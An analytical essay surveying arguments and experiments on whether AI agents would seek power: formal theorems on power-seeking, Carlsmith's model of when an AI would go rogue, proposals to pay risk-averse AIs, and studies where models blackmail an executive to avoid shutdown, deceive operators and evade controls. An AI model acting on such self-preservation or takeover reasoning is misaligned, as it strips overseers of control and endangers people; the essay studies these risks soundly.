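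He describes two kinds of misalignment that would be enough. An agent might give far too little weight to the harm of disempowering people, or it might give this harm substantial weight but value something else so much that it would accept the harm to get enough of it. For example, an agent that counts human disempowerment as −1,000 points and every million digits of pi as +1 would accept disempowerment in return for more than a billion digits.

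Training can produce the wrong goals. Thorstad mentions an agent that was rewarded for reducing the number of visibly dry tomatoes and learned to put a bucket over its head. Another learned to open chests with keys, but in places with plenty of keys it collected them and ignored the chests. He accepts that such errors will happen and that some will go undetected, but he points out that many of the examples involve very simple systems. He expects errors to become rarer and narrower as systems become more capable and train in more varied environments.

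Thorstad also argues that language models understand what people want much better than these simple systems do. The computer scientist Stuart Russell had imagined a superintelligent system that gives everyone tumours because this is the fastest way to test cures for cancer. Thorstad told OpenAI's GPT-4o to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would infect everyone. The model's answer was no, with sensible moral reasons.

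This is weak evidence about what an agent would do. The model could state the reasons against infecting people, but an agent can state the better course and still take the worse one, as with Bratman's Sam and his wine. Thorstad himself observes that announcing its plans would hardly help a system that wanted to disempower humanity. The exchange does count against the idea that a capable system must take every instruction literally.

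### What the theorem of Turner and colleagues proves

Some researchers have tried to avoid speculating about particular goals by proving that seeking power is the best way to achieve most goals. Alexander Turner and colleagues published the most influential theorem of this kind in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). Thorstad examines it in detail.

In their model, an agent moves between a finite number of states and receives a reward in each, given by a *reward function*. A discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less, as δ did for Bea and Carl. A *policy* assigns an act to each state, and it is *optimal* if no other policy earns a higher discounted total reward.

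Suppose an agent can either shut down permanently or enter a corridor that leads to three rooms, and can stay in whichever room it picks. If the agent is very far-sighted, only its final state matters. There are 24 ways to assign the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 to the four possible final states, and shutdown gets the highest reward in only 6 of them. In the other 18, entering the corridor is optimal.

This is roughly what Turner and colleagues mean by "most" reward functions. They start from any probability distribution over reward functions, then consider every version of it they can make by swapping rewards between states. An option has more power for most reward functions if at least as many of these versions favour it as favour the alternative. They define the power of a state s as

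Power(s) = [(1 − γ)/γ] × the average of [V\*(s) − R(s)]

where V\*(s) is the most the agent can earn from s onwards and R(s) is the reward for s itself. They subtract R(s) because power should depend only on what the agent can still influence, and the factor in front keeps the figure finite when γ is close to 1. If the rewards in the example are independent and equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, shutdown has a power of 0.5, because the agent simply gets whatever reward shutdown happens to have. The corridor has a power of 0.75, which is the average of the highest of three such rewards.

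The theorem generalises this example. If the paths open to an agent in one state include a relabelled copy of the paths open to it in another, the first state has at least as much power for most reward functions. Moving to the state with more paths also tends to be optimal, provided the agent can't reach either set of paths by some other act. Shutdown leaves only one path, so avoiding it is optimal for most reward functions. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that far-sighted optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense.

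The option that gives an agent more power is not always the one that most goals favour. In *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*, a blog post about an earlier theorem, Turner uses an example that Rohin Shah suggested. A student can go to college and then choose between two careers, or go to trade school for a third. She can still go to college after trade school, so trade school leaves all three careers open and gives her more power. But if each career is equally likely to be her favourite, there is a two-in-three chance that she wants one that requires college, in which case she should go there directly.

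The 2021 theorem is consistent with this example, because a student who starts at trade school reaches the college careers later, so the paths from trade school don't include a copy of the paths from college. Turner thinks agents usually seek out the future states with the most power, but the example rules out a general theorem that they do, because a detour to gain power may not be worth the delay. Gallow makes the same point with an agent whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible. If it stopped to gather resources, it would only keep you waiting.

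### Thorstad's objections to the theorem

Thorstad objects that a result about shutdown doesn't establish that agents would disempower humanity. An agent that wants to save the whales might avoid shutdown too, because being able to achieve its goals is useful to it. A preference for staying on would explain why we couldn't simply switch off an agent that already wants to disempower us, but not why it would want to. Turner and colleagues need their conjecture about resources to explain that. Gallow argues that even if agents like to keep their options open, removing humans might close some options, since it would leave fewer agents to interact with.

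Another objection concerns how the theorem counts states. Suppose we replace the shutdown state with Dreamland, a network of 100 states where the agent only counts sheep and can never leave. Dreamland contains far more options than the three rooms, so by the theorem most reward functions favour going there. If we trust this result to predict behaviour, we can make AI agents safe by telling them about Dreamland. If we think a sophisticated agent would see that Dreamland's states are all much the same, we are no longer predicting its choice by counting states, so we can't rely on such a count to predict that it will avoid shutdown either.

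A defender could say that the states of Dreamland are alike in everything an agent is likely to care about, while states of the outside world differ in many ways. That seems right to me, but it assumes that some reward functions are more likely than others, whereas swapping rewards treats them all alike.

Thorstad's most important objection is that we learn little about an agent from what it would do if its values were shuffled. He imagines choosing between helping an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. Swapping these values would make him a robber, but that doesn't mean he could easily have become one. If we add blackmail and murder to his options, three quarters of the ways of assigning his values to the options favour a crime, but he is no more likely to commit one than before.

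His upbringing made some values much more likely than others, and training may do the same for an AI agent. A later paper by Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár (2023), *Power-Seeking Can Be Probable and Predictive for Trained Agents*, tries to answer this kind of objection by considering only goals consistent with the rewards an agent received in training. This is an improvement, but many goals may fit the same training, so we still need to know which of them an agent is likely to learn.

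Despite these objections, the theorem supports the limited conclusion that we can't assume an agent will let us switch it off merely because nobody gave it the goal of staying on. If its designers want it to accept shutdown, they have to give it values that favour doing so.

### What randomly drawn desires predict

Gallow grants for the sake of argument that we should treat the desires of an AI agent, which he calls Sia, as a random draw from all possible desires. Each possible history of the world gets a number for how well it would satisfy Sia's desires. Gallow draws these numbers independently, from distributions that are symmetric around the same average. He proves that, for any two acts in a one-off decision, Sia is equally likely to prefer either one, even if one of them is seizing resources.

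With three or more acts, some may still be more likely than others to be the best. Suppose act A leads to one history for certain, while acts B and C each lead to one of four histories with equal probability, and no history can result from more than one act. The value of B or C is the average of four histories' values, so it varies only half as much from one random draw to another as the value of A does. A is therefore more often the best of the three, and also more often the worst. If the histories' values follow a bell curve, Sia chooses A about 40 per cent of the time and B and C about 30 per cent each. In Gallow's own illustration, three acts that leave different amounts to chance are chosen about 38, 33 and 29 per cent of the time.

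These biases are small. Gallow proves that, if Sia's desires can distinguish between histories according to how it acted, then when Sia has three options, each has at least a 25 per cent chance of being chosen, and when it has four, each has at least a 12.5 per cent chance. Random desires can make one act the most likely choice in a one-off decision, but its chance can't exceed 50 per cent, because Sia is equally likely to prefer any given alternative to it.

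The biases can be much larger when Sia makes a series of choices. Suppose it can take a prize today or wait for one of nine later prizes. If each prize is equally likely to be its favourite, it waits 90 per cent of the time. Gallow finds a similar bias towards keeping its desires. Suppose Sia can choose between X and Y later if it keeps its desires, but will certainly choose Y if it changes them. It then compares Y after a change with the better of X and Y without one. If the values of all three outcomes come from the same bell curve, it keeps its desires two times in three. Gallow summarises these biases in the abstract of *Instrumental Divergence*, a later version of the paper.

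Some philosophers doubt that rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, by Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a colleague, argues that an agent that abandons a goal doesn't thereby fail to take the means to it, because by then it no longer has that goal. But Sia judges the change beforehand, by the desires it still has, and will often expect abandoning them to lead to a worse outcome. Such an agent may usually keep its desires even if rationality doesn't require it to.

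Gallow warns against treating a bias towards more choices as a bias towards survival or power. Suppose Sia, an AI agent, can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette. If it plays and survives, it gets the same choice again. Most possible plans begin with playing, so if Sia picks a plan at the start and sticks to it, it is much more likely to play.

I think the best objection to Gallow's conclusion about resources came from a reader of his draft. Gallow's result about pairs compares complete plans for a long series of choices, but a forecaster may only need to predict the first step. Suppose ten plans begin by improving technology and two don't, and each of the twelve is equally likely to be the best. In any pair of plans, each is equally likely to be preferred to the other, yet the best plan begins with technology ten times out of twelve. Gallow replied that plans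 for gaining power may also leave more to chance, which counts against them, and that he had no idea which bias would be stronger in the reader's example.

So Gallow has shown only that we need to know which plans are available before we can say whether random desires make resource acquisition unlikely. Other readers doubted the random draw itself. An agent will probably value similar histories similarly, so the numbers won't be independent. One reader added that the only non-arbitrary way to assign probabilities to an agent's goals is to ask which goals its actual training tends to produce. That objection applies to any argument from "most possible goals", for or against instrumental convergence.

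### More resources than what?

The arguments so far mostly assume that AI agents would have a reason to acquire resources, and concern how much weight it would have. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin questions whether they would have this reason at all. On a widely held view, an agent has an instrumental reason to do something if and only if doing it *promotes* one of the agent's goals. Bostrom's argument therefore requires that acquiring extreme amounts of resources would promote almost any goal.

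It is natural to think that an act promotes a goal by making its achievement more likely, but this requires a baseline for comparison, and neither doing nothing nor not doing the act will work. Suppose Artie has applied for a job that he will certainly get if he does nothing, and certainly lose if he does anything else. Doing nothing promotes his goal, but it can't make him more likely to get the job than doing nothing would. Now suppose he can get another job by writing to either the chair of the department or the dean, and would write to the dean if he didn't write to the chair. Writing to the chair promotes his goal by guaranteeing him the job, but he would also have got it if he hadn't written to the chair.

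Sharadin concludes that an act promotes a goal only in comparison with a specified alternative, so instrumental reasons are contrastive, like the mid-priced shop's prices in Snedegar's example. He shows why this matters with a man called Brett, who is more likely to get whatever he wants if he cooks and eats people than if he eats poison. Brett therefore has a reason to eat people *rather than poison*, but we needn't worry about this unless those are his only choices.

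Whatever an AI agent wants, it likewise has a reason to acquire extreme resources rather than none. That reason is dangerous only if the agent can't settle for a moderate amount. A reason to acquire extreme rather than moderate resources would be much more worrying, but Sharadin denies that almost every goal provides one. If he wants to buy a stick of gum at the corner shop, a million dollars is no more useful to him than one dollar.

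A defender can reply that more money might always help a little. Suppose an agent with one dollar has a 99.9 per cent chance of getting the gum, and that with a million dollars it could pay the shopkeeper to stay open and raise the chance to 99.99 per cent. If the gum is worth 1 point, the reason to get the extra money has a weight of 0.0009. But if trying to get the million lowered the agent's chance of buying the gum by even 0.1 percentage points, it wouldn't be worth trying. The reason would be decisive only for an agent that could get the money with almost no effort or risk and had no weightier reason against taking it. Sharadin sets the question of weight aside in this paper, but he too expects such reasons to be very weak.

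An agent with an open-ended goal, such as computing as many digits of pi as possible, could always use more computers. Sharadin answers that having extreme resources may be useful even when pursuing them is not, since the pursuit is harder and can fail in worse ways. He also says that Bostrom would have to show that superintelligent agents will mostly have open-ended goals. Bostrom's defenders may be able to show this, because a company might well build an agent to make as much money as possible. But their argument would then rely on what companies are likely to build rather than on what is true of almost all goals.

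Sharadin also considers a different account, on which an act promotes a goal by making the world fit it better. If an agent wants to count every grain of sand on a beach, a world where it has counted 99 per cent of the grains fits its goal better than one where it has counted half. Acquiring resources doesn't by itself improve the fit, so this account supports Bostrom's argument even less. But resources are useful largely because they help an agent achieve its goals later, and the account leaves this out.

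### When power does predict a choice

Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) replies to Gallow and to an earlier paper by Thorstad. Tarsney accepts that nobody had yet given a satisfactory general proof that power is a convergent instrumental goal, and tries to establish the part of the claim he thinks is true.

Tarsney's agent makes choices in a decision tree, where each branch leads to further choices, chance events or final outcomes. At any point, it can bring about some set of *lotteries*, which are assignments of probabilities to the outcomes. The agent maximises expected utility, but we don't know its utilities. Tarsney assumes only that any assignment of utilities is as likely as the same assignment with outcomes swapped, that we can't rule out any range of utilities in advance, and that the agent isn't indifferent between all the outcomes. He doesn't assume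 that the utilities are independent of one another.

Roughly, an agent has more power when it can bring about a wider range of lotteries. Tarsney gives four precise definitions of "wider" and works out how likely an agent with random utilities is to choose the more powerful of two positions.

| What the more powerful position offers | Chance that the agent chooses it |
|---|---|
| Every lottery the other position offers, and more | More than 50% |
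| Every lottery the other position offers, with room to change each one slightly in any direction | 100% |
| A copy of the other position's lotteries with the outcomes relabelled, and more | At least 50% |
| A relabelled copy, with room to change each lottery slightly in any direction | More than 50% |

The certainty in the second row arises because an agent in the stronger position can improve on the best lottery available in the weaker one by moving a little probability from an outcome it likes less to one it likes more. Money or computing power might approximate this kind of power if they made an agent better at whatever it tried to do.

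Gallow had complained that if "power" means an ability to pursue one's ends with no drawbacks, it is trivially useful, but so is an equally harmless ability to dance the Macarena. Tarsney grants that his first results are elementary, but argues that they apply to some of the means on Bostrom's list. A surviving agent can usually remain inactive, as a destroyed one must, but it also has other options. Information that takes nothing to acquire can't reduce an agent's options, since the agent can ignore it.

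Tarsney also points out that an agent will accept some risk to gain the kind of power in the second row. But the risk may have to be tiny, because his result guarantees only that every such agent gives this kind of power some weight. Real choices also usually require an agent to give something up to gain something else, and then we may be unable to tell which position has more power under any of the four definitions.

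Tarsney proves that no definition of power could rank every pair of positions and still predict what agents with unknown utilities will tend to choose. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one of them, leaving the other three equally likely. In the other, it can raise the probability of any one of them to a half, leaving the other three at a sixth each.

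| Agent's utilities | Rule out one outcome | Make one outcome likelier |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for three outcomes, 0 for the fourth | 1 | 0.83 |
| 1 for one outcome, 0 for the other three | 0.33 | 0.5 |

An agent that is easy to please wants the power to avoid the one bad outcome, while one that is hard to please wants the power to bring about the one good outcome. We can't say which position an agent will choose unless we know which kind we are likely to face.

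The difficulty disappears if an agent can get *absolute power*, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position is better for an agent that maximises expected utility. Near-absolute power is almost as good, so it would tempt most such agents unless they already expected to do very well or seeking it had very serious drawbacks. Tarsney therefore thinks that convergence predicts more about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power than about agents in a world like ours, where even the most powerful people can't hope for anything like absolute power. Seeking power in our world is also risky and rules out attractive alternatives, such as a quiet private life.

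Tarsney leaves several steps of the argument for catastrophe open. An agent might dislike seeking power for its own sake. He suggests that if we know nothing about its preferences, we should think it equally likely to be attracted to power for its own sake, so agents might still choose more power on balance. But developers may be able to train agents to avoid seeking power, and he doesn't claim that real AI agents will have anything like random goals. One agent's power also doesn't always reduce another's. If everyone ordering a pizza would give way to anyone who suggested a topping, each of them has absolute power over the pizza. But when agents want different things and won't give way, one gains power partly by taking it from the others.

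Tarsney also notes that a 50 per cent chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be more than enough to worry about. So it is not reassuring that random desires rarely make power-seeking certain. He says we would most like to know how likely an agent would be to seek power when its chance of success was limited and failure would leave it much worse off. That depends on how much it could gain. Suppose its utilities run from 0 to 1. If it expects only 0.2 without absolute power, it could gain 0.8 by getting it, but if it already expects 0.95, it could gain only 0.05.

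## What would make an AI agent's reason to seize power decisive

In *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith breaks Tarsney's question about risky bids for power into parts. He thinks writers on AI risk, including himself in earlier work, have often moved too quickly from claiming that power would be useful to an agent to claiming that the agent would rationally seize it. Whether seizing power is rational depends on what else the agent wants and what else it could do.

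### Which agents could choose to seize power

Carlsmith calls an AI agent's behaviour *rogue* if it seeks or keeps power in harmful ways that nobody intended. Some of his conditions for rogue behaviour concern agency. The agent must be able to search for plans, compare them and carry one out, and its behaviour in the case at hand must result from that planning. A language model might, for example, write a decent business plan without choosing its words based on their predicted effects. The agent must also stick to its plan, as people often fail to do when they resolve to go to the gym.

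Finally, the agent must consider a rogue plan. An honest employee may never think of embezzling money because she would reject the idea at once. But an agent might also overlook a rogue plan it would have liked. Carlsmith finds relying on this more worrying, since our safety would then depend on a very intelligent system continuing to make mistakes.

His conditions on motivation are that the agent cares about some outcome in the world, and does so over a long enough period to get power and use it. If an agent has ten minutes to finish a coding task, hacking into more computers may take too long to be worthwhile. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) similarly finds, using a discount factor, that short-sighted agents don't confront humans even when they face a considerable risk of shutdown.

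Suppose an attempt to seize power loses an agent 4 points now and gains it 1 point in every later month. The later gains are worth δ/(1 − δ) points now, which is more than 4 only if δ is above 0.8. Patience therefore makes this agent less cooperative, because the benefits of power come later. It had the opposite effect on Bea, whose losses from cheating Carl came later. According to the same analysis, people who expect an agent to turn on them may shut it down first. An agent that expects this has less reason to wait, as Fearon's states did when striking first was an advantage.

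Carlsmith expects companies to build agents that meet these conditions, or come close, because they want AI systems that can run a business or spend a week on a software project. He is less sure about the long time horizon, since many useful tasks are short. He finds it much less clear whether agents will meet his last condition, on incentives, which requires that going rogue be the best option overall given what the agent wants.

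### The employee who could steal $10 million

To analyse this condition, Carlsmith compares an agent's best rogue option with its best cooperative one. Besides the agent's estimate of its chance of success, four factors matter:

- *Satisfaction* is how good the best cooperative option is for the agent.
- *Ambition* is how much it values the power it would have if it succeeded.
- *Inhibition* is how much it dislikes what it would have to do to succeed.
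- *Failure aversion* is how much it dislikes trying and failing.

His example is an employee who could hack into her company's payment system and steal about $10 million. She thinks she has an even chance of getting away with it. She will have to live abroad under a false name if she does, and may go to prison if she doesn't. Either way she will have to lie and steal, which she would rather not do.

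Carlsmith gives no values, so suppose that keeping her job is worth 40 points to her, a successful theft 100 and a failed one −60, and that the lying and stealing count 20 points against the theft whether or not it succeeds. If p is her chance of success, the theft is worth

100p − 60(1 − p) − 20 = 160p − 80

At 50 per cent the theft's value is 0, so she keeps her job. Above 75 per cent its value exceeds 40, and the theft becomes the better option. The money is a strong reason to steal in both cases, but her reasons for stealing are decisive only in the second.

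| Change to the example | Chance of success above which she steals |
|---|---|
| None | 75% |
| Her job is worth 60 | 87.5% |
| A successful theft is worth 80 | 85.7% |
| A failed theft is worth −140 | 83.3% |
| The lying and stealing count 40 points against the theft | 87.5% |
| Her job is worth 0 | 50% |

The last row represents a worry that a reader raised about *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, an earlier version of Carlsmith's analysis. The reader expected a misaligned agent's values to overlap so little with ours that it would gain almost nothing from cooperating. Such an agent would accept much worse odds than a contented employee would.

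Carlsmith distinguishes *motivation control*, which shapes what an agent wants, from *option control*, which shapes what it can do. If the employee had an 80 per cent chance of success, the theft would be worth 48 and she would steal. If better security cut her chance to 70 per cent, the theft would be worth only 32 and she would stay, although she would be no more honest than before. Societies prevent crime both ways, by making it difficult and by teaching children that it is wrong. Carlsmith thinks work on AI safety has focused too much on the extremes, where developers either trust an agent with any amount of power or assume that its motives are as bad as possible.

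He admits that the four factors may not separate neatly. An employee might refuse to steal because giving up a good job for more money would be greedy. Her inhibition would then depend partly on her alternative to stealing, so a fixed number would misrepresent it.

### When a weak reason is enough

If the employee is 99 per cent sure of success, the theft is worth 78.4 points to her. It would be worth 98.4 if she didn't mind lying and stealing, so her inhibition would have to exceed 58.4 to stop her. Her fear of failure hardly matters any more. If her inhibition stayed the same, failure would have to be worse than −3,900 to deter her.

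Suppose she also finds a way to get the money without doing anything she minds. Even if a successful theft were worth only 41 to her, 1 point more than her job, she would steal as long as she was at least 99.1 per cent sure of success. In the original example, she kept her job at even odds, although success was worth 60 points more than staying.

Carlsmith thinks the classic argument for AI catastrophe relies on this effect. Bostrom wrote about a superintelligent agent with a *decisive strategic advantage*, meaning technological and other advantages large enough to achieve complete world domination. Carlsmith considers a slightly stronger condition, in which the agent could take over very easily and in many ways. The agent could ignore the prospect of failure because it would almost certainly succeed, and with so many routes to power, it could probably find one that violated none of its inhibitions.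 It would then take over if it preferred the result even slightly to the best it could get by cooperating, so a very weak form of instrumental convergence would be enough.

Bostrom imagines an AI agent whose task is to make a single paperclip, and which takes over the world to be surer that it has succeeded. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* shows how much the agent's reason to take over depends on easy success. If the attempt carried a 1 per cent risk that people would shut the agent down and destroy its paperclip, it would look much less appealing. An agent already 99.9 per cent sure of having made the paperclip could gain at most 0.1 percentage points of certainty by taking over, and the risk of losing the paperclip would be ten times as large.

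A takeover may not be worthwhile even if it is certain to succeed. In that earlier version, Carlsmith observes that someone might like to be handed a flourishing kingdom but not want to rule it if he first had to destroy it with nuclear weapons. A person who wanted both a paperclip and a week with his family wouldn't leave home for a month to conquer the world just to get the paperclip. Another reader added that an AI agent could sell its labour lawfully and buy an enormous number of paperclips. This reader argued that as takeover becomes easier, its advantage over trade and compromise may shrink. Similarly, the employee's job may be worth nearly as much to her as the stolen money. This is a good reason not to assume that an easy takeover is attractive, but it applies only if people continue to let the agent trade.

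### Would success be nearly certain?

Carlsmith finds it "disturbingly plausible" that the first superintelligent agent would have a decisive strategic advantage if AI capabilities grew extremely fast, but he doesn't think this is obvious. Somewhat weaker AI systems would already exist, and the agent's developers could have used them to improve security and monitor the agent. Rival companies might also have agents that were nearly as capable.

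He also doubts that an agent with many routes to power could always find one that its inhibitions don't rule out. If developers could reliably make it averse to lying, manipulating people, hacking and doing anything they would disapprove of, those aversions might rule out most of the routes. This argument depends on developers being able to instil the aversions, which people who expect misalignment doubt.

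Carlsmith's best guess is that even a minimal superintelligence could easily break through today's defences. And if people use other powerful agents to keep one agent in check, they may be vulnerable to all of them acting together. He calls the general problem a *global vulnerability condition*, in which people would stay in control only if they restricted what AI agents could do, or if the agents chose not to seek power despite a substantial chance of success. He thinks AI development is probably heading towards such a condition. Coordination would raise the agents' chance of success, but agents with different goals could each expect to control less of the result, so their ambition would give them less reason to join.

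### Paying agents not to rebel

People could make cooperation more rewarding instead of making rebellion harder. Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill, in Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), propose paying AI agents and letting them spend the money largely as they like, so that a misaligned agent would have something to lose. But if an agent values resources in proportion to their amount and has a 50 per cent chance of taking over the universe, people would have to offer it at least half the universe to secure its cooperation.

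They therefore recommend training agents to be risk-averse about resources, with a utility function that approximates

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

where w is the agent's wealth. Utility rises with wealth but never passes 1. If α is 0.01 per dollar, $100 is worth 0.63, $394 is worth 0.98 and the whole universe is worth 1.

Suppose such an agent thinks that a rebellion has a 50 per cent chance of success and that there is a 51 per cent chance people will keep their promise to pay it. Rebelling is then worth 0.5, while cooperating in return for $394 is worth 0.51 × roughly 0.98, which is very slightly more, so the agent cooperates. If it discounts future payments by 10 per cent a year, $394 is equivalent to about 10 cents a day. Thornley and MacAskill advise paying much more than this, partly because developers might misjudge how risk-averse an agent is and partly because AI systems may turn out to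 have moral claims.

The deal works only if the agent thinks payment is more likely than a successful rebellion. If it thinks payment is 99.9 per cent likely and a rebellion would have a 99 per cent chance of success, about $471 is enough to make it cooperate. But if it thinks payment is only 98 per cent likely, cooperating can never be worth more than 0.98 to it, while rebelling is worth 0.99, so no sum is enough. Thornley and MacAskill accept this limit and hope to make deals with earlier, less powerful agents, which might take money to reveal their own misalignment or to help with safety research.

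Developers also should not make agents as risk-averse as possible. Suppose an agent can either cooperate for a 51 per cent chance of $394 or steal $10 with a 99 per cent chance of getting away with it. If its level of risk aversion, α, is 0.01, stealing has an expected utility of only 0.09 and the agent cooperates. If α is 0.1, stealing has an expected utility of 0.63, compared with 0.51 for cooperating, so the agent steals.

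In an online discussion of *Risk-Averse AIs*, one reader suggested that cautious agents might take the money until they could rebel more safely. Another objected that good work sometimes requires risk, since an AI that runs a large company, for example, has to be willing to stake resources on uncertain projects. The first reader also argued that a failed takeover would be much more persuasive evidence of danger than a paid confession. The reply was that an agent would need a real chance of success before it tried, perhaps more than 1 per cent, and that this is a lot of risk to accept for evidence.

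Whether developers could instil this kind of risk aversion is a separate question. They would have to train agents on small gambles and hope that the preference also held when the universe was at stake. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) wrote short first-person descriptions of a risk-averse agent and trained four open models to respond as though the description were always in their instructions. The two Gemma models performed nearly as well as the same models given the description in their instructions, while the two Qwen models improved much less.

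The researchers compared these models with others trained directly on the test, which involved choosing between listed gambles. When they removed the list and asked the models to divide a budget freely, the models trained on the test often put everything on the gamble. So a model's choices from a menu may be a poor guide to how it uses resources. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* describes an earlier attempt to train an open model on low stakes. According to Dhoot and colleagues, the preference carried over only partly to much higher stakes.

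Their own training also had the side effect of making all four models more inclined to prefer immediate rewards. A short-sighted agent has less use for power, as Carlsmith's conditions imply, but it also values a promised salary less.

### Giving language models a reason to misbehave

Researchers can't test a language model with a prize as large as control of the universe, but they can give it a smaller reason to misbehave and count how often it does. The best-known example is Anthropic's 2025 study *Agentic Misalignment*. In one scenario, a model handled email for a fictional company. The messages revealed that an executive was going to shut the model down that afternoon and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail him in 96 per cent of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent.

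These rates are high partly because the researchers made blackmail such an obvious move. *AM-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls the scenarios contrived and criticises their artificial urgency. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment team, who said the point of the exercise was "to have something to describe to policymakers". The researchers therefore didn't choose the scenario to be typical of a model's work, though that doesn't make the results false.

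The models may also have noticed that the situation was artificial. When Claude Opus 4 wrote that it thought the scenario was real, it used blackmail 55.1 per cent of the time, compared with 6.5 per cent when it wrote that it was probably in a test. This comparison sorts runs by what the model wrote, so it doesn't prove that the model's belief made the difference. But it is evidence against the idea that the model misbehaved only because it knew nothing was at stake.

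*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic later used the blackmail problem to try out new training methods. According to Anthropic's summary, as quoted on a link blog, no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has used blackmail in the evaluation. *Narration-of-Thought* (Cooper and Velásquez, 2026) also reports no harmful acts in 48 runs of two scenarios based on the 2025 study, but a model that misbehaved 6 per cent of the time would still have about a one in twenty chance of committing no harmful acts in that many runs. Cooper and Velásquez call for less public tests, since newer models may have learned to recognise these well-known scenarios as tests.

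Newer models still misbehave in other ways. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes cases in which they sabotaged code, assisted fraud, mislabelled data and coached whistleblowers.

### Taking the reason away

To test whether the threat of shutdown causes a model's behaviour, researchers have to remove the threat and see whether the behaviour changes, because a single rate can't show this. Zhang and colleagues did this with ten models in 35 office scenarios, five in each of seven industries. They based their design on a theory from criminology that people commit fraud when they are under pressure, have an opportunity and can justify it to themselves.

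The pressure in each scenario was a threat to something that the instrumental convergence thesis predicts an agent would want, such as staying in operation, keeping its goals or having access to data. The opportunity was a chance to do something like deceive its operators or get round their controls. The model came across both while doing routine tasks, with no deadline to hurry it. Each model went through each scenario 25 times, and a second model, GPT-5 mini, decided whether it had misbehaved. These are the rates for seven of the ten:

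| Model | Neither | Threat only | Opportunity only | Threat and opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.3% | 34.9% | 34.5% | 62.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.7% | 14.1% | 35.1% | 54.6% |
| Grok 4.20 | 1.3% | 9.5% | 31.2% | 36.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.1% | 6.7% | 18.4% | 33.1% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.8% | 5.0% | 20.2% | 18.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 3.8% | 2.9% | 4.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.2% |

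All of these models faced the same threats and opportunities, yet their rates of misbehaviour run from almost zero to 62 per cent. Anyone who expected them to misbehave whenever it would help them keep their goals or stay in operation would have been wrong about most of them most of the time. The rates are close to zero when there is neither a threat nor an opportunity, which suggests that the models seldom misbehaved without prompting from the situation. However, GPT-5 mini sometimes mistook neutral phrases for malicious ones, so the smallest differences between models may mean nothing.

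We can use the logit model to estimate how much the threat counts. Adding it to the opportunity raises Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate from 34.5 to 62.1 per cent, which corresponds to 1.1 units. The threat is worth 0.8 units for DeepSeek-R1 and only 0.2 for Grok 4.20. For GPT-5.4 nano the estimate is −0.1, so the threat apparently added nothing. Grok usually behaved well, but when it didn't, the opportunity alone seems to have been enough in most cases. Like Davidson's man who exercises, Grok may have had a reason, here the threat, without acting on it.

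These estimates are only averages. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate, for example, varied with the kind of threat and reached 84.6 per cent for one of them. A unit in the logit model also depends on how random an AI model's choices are, so the same threat could have equal weight in two AI models and still appear weaker in the one whose choices are more random.

### Do the models know what they are doing?

Carlsmith's conditions require an agent to see the rogue option and choose it for what it would achieve. Zhang and colleagues checked the models' written reasoning for four things: awareness of the threat, awareness of the opportunity, recognition that using it would be inappropriate, and a justification for the choice. Gemini 3 Flash was misaligned in 54.6 per cent of its responses, but only 30 per cent of its responses contained all four, so at least 45 per cent of the misaligned ones lacked one or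 more.

Some of this misbehaviour may therefore be careless rather than strategic, although a model may not write down everything that affects what it does. A model that recognises in writing that an act would be inappropriate but does it anyway looks more like Bratman's Sam with his wine. But "inappropriate" is weaker than "worse, all things considered", so the comparison with akrasia is loose. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote out all four elements 99.8 per cent of the time and hardly ever misbehaved, so seeing the opportunity clearly doesn't by itself lead a model to take it.

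An explicit long-term goal can make a model much more likely to scheme, which means to pursue an aim covertly. *SchemeArena* (2026) reports tests of four older models with and without pressure, and with and without such a goal. With the goal, the models' rates of scheming rose sharply to between 74 and 81 per cent. This fits Carlsmith's condition that an agent has to care about some later outcome. The researchers supplied the goal, so the result doesn't show that a model would form one by itself. The models may also have been trying to do what they thought their instructions required.

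### Why a low rate is hard to interpret

A model that never misbehaves may have nothing to gain from misbehaving, or it may have a strong reason to do it and even stronger reasons not to. Using the employee's values, suppose two agents both value cooperation at 40 and failure at −60, and both count the means of going rogue as 20 points against it. The first values success at 50 and the second at 100. With an even chance of success, going rogue is worth −25 to the first and 0 to the second, so both cooperate, and an experimenter might record a rate of misbehaviour close to zero for each. At 99 per cent, going rogue is worth 28.9 to the first and 78.4 to the second, so only the second goes rogue.

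To tell the two apart, an experimenter would have to repeat the test with better and better odds of success. This is feasible for blackmail or fraud in a simulated office. But an experimenter could offer such odds of seizing power over the world only in a simulation, and a capable agent might recognise that it was in one.
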